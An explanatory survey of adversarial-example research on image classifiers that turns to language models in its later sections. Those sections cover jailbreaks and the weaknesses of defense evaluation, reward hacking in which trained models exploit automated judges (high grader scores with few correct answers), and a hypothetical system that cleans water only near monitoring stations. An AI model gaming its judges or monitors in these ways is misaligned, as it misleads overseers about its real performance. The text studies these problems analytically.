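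Nakkiran also showed that such bugs can arise when the data contain no non-robust features. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple robust classifier exists, but when a network was trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, changing each pixel by just 0.01 changed its answer. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

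Engstrom and colleagues replied that this does not affect their main point, because if some adversarial examples come from useful features, fixing every bug would still leave those examples. They added that if shared features cause transfer, one would expect to find examples that do not transfer between models and from which a model learns nothing useful.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial change also altered the copies' average prediction. If it did, they took the change to have altered features of the data, and if not, they called it an *adversarial bug*, a blind spot specific to that network.

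The two kinds also respond differently to the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes that developers commonly apply during training. After such changes, standard adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer went back to their true label.

Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs were common only when the budget was small. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks changed the copies' predictions by less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. These figures cover only what a standard attack finds. Other errors may exist, as Nakkiran's 98.6% success rate at the same budget shows.

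Fixing bugs alone also helped only at small budgets. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and greatly reduced the share of bugs, but at 8/255 robust accuracy was still only 0.6%. The change needed to alter the data's features averaged 0.013 per pixel with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This strongly supports the reply to Nakkiran.

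But Crawford and colleagues' results weaken another part of the 2019 account. Bugs don't explain why the robustified dataset fails at 8/255, since most successful attacks there used features. The network had again learned non-robust features, even though the pictures were meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues infer that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, and that a network's features depend on how it processes pictures as well as on the dataset.

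Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose one way processing could matter. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap and small changes to several can disturb another. In toy models, changing either the amount of superposition or the robustness changed the other. In a real image network, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, so it is still a conjecture that superposition helps cause adversarial examples there.

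### The inputs a network accepts

For each CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues studied all inputs to which a network assigns a probability above 90%, rather than only test pictures. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network assigned 90% probability to the class, such as "cat".

They used two measures of how many dimensions the samples covered. The first, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the samples' variance in one principal direction. It equals 3,072 if the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions and 1 if they vary in only one. The second uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors and gives only a lower bound for networks.

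| Set of inputs for one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbor measure |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so an ordinary network classifies vastly more inputs as cats than people would, and samples of these inputs look like static. If the "cat" set nearly fills the space, any picture of a truck is close to a "cat" input. Salvatore and colleagues tested this reasoning in a toy model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. As d rose to its maximum, the squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50. The toy model predicts the right trend, but it doesn't explain why such small changes are enough, because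 a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3.

Across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy and a greater distance from random noise to the set. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the dimensions for horse, dog and deer had fallen to between 80 and 140, and the samples for those classes were recognizable animals. The problem also occurs without training on class labels. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, accepted inputs spanning about 2,650 dimensions for both "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". At full resolution, the dimension for a string of random letters was about as high as for a real caption.

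The evidence that dimension matters is mostly correlational. Nobody had trained the 18 networks specifically to have a lower dimension, so adversarial training may have reduced dimension and raised robustness separately. One network had 43% robust accuracy although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, so a network can gain a good deal of robustness while its dimension stays far above that of photographs.

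The comparison with people is also uneven, because it uses CIFAR-10 photographs to represent everything a person would accept as a cat. People also recognize cats in drawings and in photographs covered in mild static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. The network's samples started as pure static. People would surely reject most of them, so a gap would remain, but its true size is unknown.

Salvatore and colleagues present their hypothesis as a rival to the feature account. They argue that if particular features were the whole cause, robust networks would only ignore those features, whereas the entire set of inputs these networks accept shrinks. The two explanations may be closer than this suggests, because a network that stops relying on faint patterns should also stop accepting static that contains them.

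### Whether any classifier could be robust

Some theorems suggest that no classifier can be robust, but they depend on how the data are spread out. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and a classifier that must label every point. Take a class whose label covers at most half the sphere. A random member of it is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

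1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread. With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, only about one point in 7 million can be safe. But if V is 10 million, the formula guarantees nothing, and classes of real images are far from evenly spread.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if some class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and that one does exist if all the classes are concentrated and well separated. Human vision suggests that natural images meet these conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured real image classes and found them much more concentrated than the theorems typically assume. At higher resolution, the classes were even more concentrated, but attacks became easier. Shafahi and colleagues themselves called the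 question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

### What a solution would need

If the linear explanation is mainly right, a solution needs networks whose output changes slowly as the pixels change. Smoother training would be enough if most adversarial examples were bugs, but the results at 8/255 are evidence against that. If non-robust features are the main cause, higher clean accuracy won't make networks robust by itself, because those features help make the networks accurate. Developers would have to build in people's judgments about what is irrelevant, and a limit on pixel changes captures only a small part of those judgments.

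The dimension hypothesis gives researchers a target they can measure without running an attack. A solution would have to make networks reject nearly all the static they now accept. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training a network for lower dimension without adversarial examples and then attacking it.

The inevitability theorems do not rule out a robust classifier of natural images, but Pal and colleagues point out that proving one exists does not show how to find it. The network may also have to be larger. *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026) describes a theorem that, for any fixed ReLU architecture, there is a training set on which no network of that architecture is both accurate and stable, although a larger network is.

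## Language models and the argument about alignment, 2023 to 2026

An image classifier that falls for adversarial examples mislabels pictures. Some researchers expect the same weakness to do far more damage in AI systems that make plans and act on them. Their worry is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The pessimistic argument runs roughly like this:

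1. Training makes a model behave well on typical inputs.
2. A search for bad behavior still finds inputs that cause it.
3. More than a decade of work has not removed such inputs, even for tiny pictures in ten classes.
4. An AI system would learn human values through the same kind of training.
5. Its values will therefore also fail when something searches hard for their errors.

The record on images is good evidence for the argument up to the point about tiny pictures. The step from recognizing cats to having values is much less certain, and "fail" could mean several things. Users might get a model to produce harmful output. A model trained to score well with an automated judge might exploit the judge's errors. A model might also pursue bad goals when nobody is attacking it. Evidence for one of these failures isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

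### Users who want harmful output

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to answer such a request anyway.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Carlini presented the history of image defenses as a warning about their field's future. Carlini studies attackers partly because they give an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is very unlikely to deceive them by accident. A successful attack, however, proves only that a failure is possible. The failure may be extremely rare without an attacker, just as random noise seldom fools an image classifier.

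Carlini thought alignment researchers had the harder problem. An image classifier only has to keep giving the original label, and the gradient shows a tester where to look for errors. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and an automated search would need a smoother measure anyway. Text also comes in discrete tokens, so a tester can't change a word by 3% as they could a pixel. Carlini expected researchers to claim robustness without defining it and then check the claims by hand. Carlini advised them to choose alignment problems that don't include the whole adversarial example problem, warning that otherwise "you're going to lose."

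When an audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might be a lot easier. An image can have a million continuous inputs, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens. Counting the possible inputs makes this advantage look smaller. A thousand tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts, whereas a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows only about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, and nobody has solved adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Carlini's bigger concern was testing. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

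Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned these worries into a general complaint in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. (LLMs are large language models.) Carlini is one of the four authors, so the paper extends the talk's argument but does not independently confirm it.

They argue that the problems have become harder to define, because a forbidden output is bad whatever the input looks like. Image researchers had a reason to limit the attacker to small changes, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. No similar limit makes sense for prompts. Attackers who have a language model's weights may also retrain it, which would be a pointless attack on a classifier because anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

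The problems are also harder to solve for language models than for image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people, so developers could generate strong new attacks throughout training. For language models, human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, according to Rando and colleagues, and developers mostly train against attacks they already know. This may be changing now that AI agents have written attack algorithms that outperform other algorithms, but that result doesn't show that they outperform people.

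Finally, it is harder to tell whether a defense works. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defense that filters answers with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may be testing different systems.

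Rando and colleagues respond to two arguments for optimism. The first is that language models seem easier to secure than classifiers. A classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what the model must never say. The second argument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. In October 2025, researchers tested 12 published defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

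A better reason for hope is that no single defense has to be perfect. A company can combine refusal training with separate models that screen prompts and answers. Three layers that each miss 5% of attempts would let through one attempt in 8,000 if their misses were independent, but they won't be, because a skilled attacker looks for inputs that beat all three at once. Still, each attempt takes time, and a company can close the accounts of people who keep trying. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly protected users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test a complicated, secret system.

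When developers report that testers found no universal jailbreak, they mean that nobody found a single approach that worked on nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The claim covers only those testers, who had limited time with one version of the system. They may have got some forbidden answers, and a universal jailbreak may still exist. Like robust accuracy, the result depends on the strongest attacks tried. It may nevertheless be a sensible thing to measure if a person would need many correct answers to do serious harm.

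### Models that learn to please a judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then changes the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, this training pushes the language model toward it, even without an attacker.

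*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rated this risk for several alignment methods. It rated the risk high for RLHF and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, and low to medium for imitating human examples and for inspecting a model with auditing tools. The ratings are subjective, but they reflect the fact that a model gains by fooling a judge when it learns from the judge's scores, and not when it copies examples. The FAR.AI researchers worried less about attackers fooling a finished system, since a system with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous just because someone can trick it.

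How much can training against an imperfect judge achieve? Experiments in 2023 found that true quality rises at first and then stalls or falls as training moves a model away from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of human feedback. In their simplified theory, each possible answer has an independent true quality, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People have compared M pairs of answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true quality over the starting model is then at most

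σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The logarithm reflects the judge's limited information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no method can do better than pick the best relevant answer among them, and the best of N draws from a bell curve grows only as σ√(2 ln N). With 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, the ceiling is about 5.2σ if every answer is relevant. Doubling the data raises it to 5.3σ. Doubling the ceiling would take about 6.5 × 10²² comparisons.

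Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on the preferences of a 70-billion-weight model, which they used in place of people. The predicted dependence on data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

This limits progress but doesn't predict a collapse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for any amount of optimization, some judge and set of comparisons keep the gain within a constant factor of the optimum. Quality falls only if the judge is badly wrong about some answers that training can reach.

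The judges used in practice can often be fooled. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with a grader scoring its answers against a rubric. The grader's score and the score on a separate health test rose together until about step 240, when the test score peaked at 31.2%. The test score then declined while the grader's score kept rising to 72%, leaving a gap of 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

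In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics using only scores from judges that assess each step of the reasoning. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, yet fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. One judge rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning, while the other rewarded writing very little, which left few errors to find. The model had only 1.5 billion weights and might have failed at these problems anyway, so the experiment is better evidence that the judges gave undeserved scores than that training made the model worse.

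The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate judge, when they move a model far from its starting point.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. They can also keep asking people to compare the model's newest answers. The reward model then only has to score the language model's current answers correctly, and every exploit that people notice becomes training data. The problem is much harder for an image classifier, which must withstand every change within the perturbation budget. But repeated comparison works only if people can recognize bad answers and correct the reward model's errors faster than the language model finds new ones. Both are harder when a model does work that people can't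 easily check.

### From perception to values

So far, either a user or the training process has always been searching for errors. The most worrying version of the argument is about a model that has finished training and acts on its own values.

Salvatore and colleagues call their work on images a "cautionary tale" for alignment. They write that getting an AI system to behave well across all possible images and texts may be even harder than getting it to perceive images correctly. But they measured only perception, and they leave the extension to language for future work. Nobody can check every case in a huge input space, but that doesn't mean anything will search for the bad ones.

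Suppose two AI systems manage a reservoir. One searches for the plan that a learned judge of water quality will rate highest. A plan that exploits an error in the judge counts as a complete success for this system, so its plans become more dangerous as it gets better at planning. The other system has clean water as its goal. Its idea of clean water is also imperfect, but a plan that leaves the water dirty doesn't serve its goal, even if it would mistakenly rate that plan highly. If it can predict such a mistake, it has a reason to avoid it. This system uses its values to guide its search and doesn't search for whatever would score highest on them. Its values therefore have to work only in the situations it encounters, which is a much weaker requirement than working on every possible input. Similarly, parents who love their children are guided by that love without looking for the image that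 would trigger the strongest possible feeling of it.

The amount of search also matters. Suppose one plan in a million gets a wildly inflated rating. Someone who considers five random plans will meet one about once in 200,000 decisions. A program that rates ten million random plans and picks the highest will almost certainly choose one. A system that considers a few sensible plans therefore avoids most of the problem, unless the process that generated those plans had already selected them for their ratings.

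The weak point in this defense is how the system acquires the goal of clean water. If developers reward good readings at the monitoring stations, good readings may become the system's goal. It could then clean the water near the stations and ignore the rest, and it would be achieving its goal rather than fooling itself. Even a system with nearly the right goal may have trouble with borderline cases. As it looks for cheaper ways to clean the water, it will keep coming across these cases and will have to decide how much contamination still counts as clean.

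The research on images is relevant to alignment even when there is no attacker. A classifier's reliance on non-robust features does no harm on typical photographs, but a system that acts can change the world, and if it optimizes hard, it may bring about situations where the features it learned no longer match the intended meaning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes the related suggestion that optimization pushes models toward whatever their judges can't detect, and that this can lead to broader misalignment. This is a hypothesis about how bad goals might arise, and the decline in answer quality doesn't establish it.

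Image generators are a reason for some optimism. They rarely leave the nostrils off a face, though nobody wrote a rule that faces have them, so learned concepts can be much more complete than anything a programmer would write down. But generators mostly produce typical examples, and producing an output with an extremely high score is a different task. If only one possible output in a trillion scores that high, a million training examples will almost certainly include none, and the model has to extrapolate from lower-scoring ones.

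Some evidence also suggests that networks can come to share people's perception. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained networks, then altered images to fool them. The same alterations changed what people saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. A hopeful interpretation is that better training can reduce the strange errors ordinary networks make. But the result can also be read as a sign that people have exploitable errors too, which would be a problem for any method that relies on human judges.

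It is also unclear how to apply adversarial training to values. For images, researchers assume that a picture keeps its label under any change within a set limit. Plans have no obvious equivalent, because a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a terrible one. People would have to judge each altered plan, which is slow, and the most carefully optimized plans might fool them.

High ability and more thinking don't seem to make a system robust automatically. The best test of this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human and looks many moves ahead. The opponent used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. More lookahead made KataGo harder to beat, but the researchers could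 still exploit it when it examined 10 million positions per move. Go is a narrow game, however, and KataGo can't check whether its opponent is trying to trick it. The comparison with classifiers may still be unfair to more capable agents, which can reconsider, gather more information and detect that something is odd, whereas a classifier processes a picture only once.

However, an AI system may not need perfect robustness to be safe. The FAR.AI researchers propose to call robustness solved when "systems cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". They mean this as a low bar. A system could meet it even if an attacker could always trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade, or could briefly divert most of its resources, as long as the diversion did no permanent harm and the attacker eventually ran out of tricks. A robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 does not show whether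 a system meets this standard, because it does not measure how much damage the errors would do.

An AI system that had taken over the world might meet the definition simply because nobody was left to exploit it. Even by this low standard, the researchers in March 2023 gave only a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transformed society, with a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be.

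They put more hope in alignment methods that still work when the models involved are exploitable, which fits Carlini's advice to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples. Relying on these methods may limit what models can do. They expect imitating human examples, one of the safest methods on their list, to reach only about human performance.
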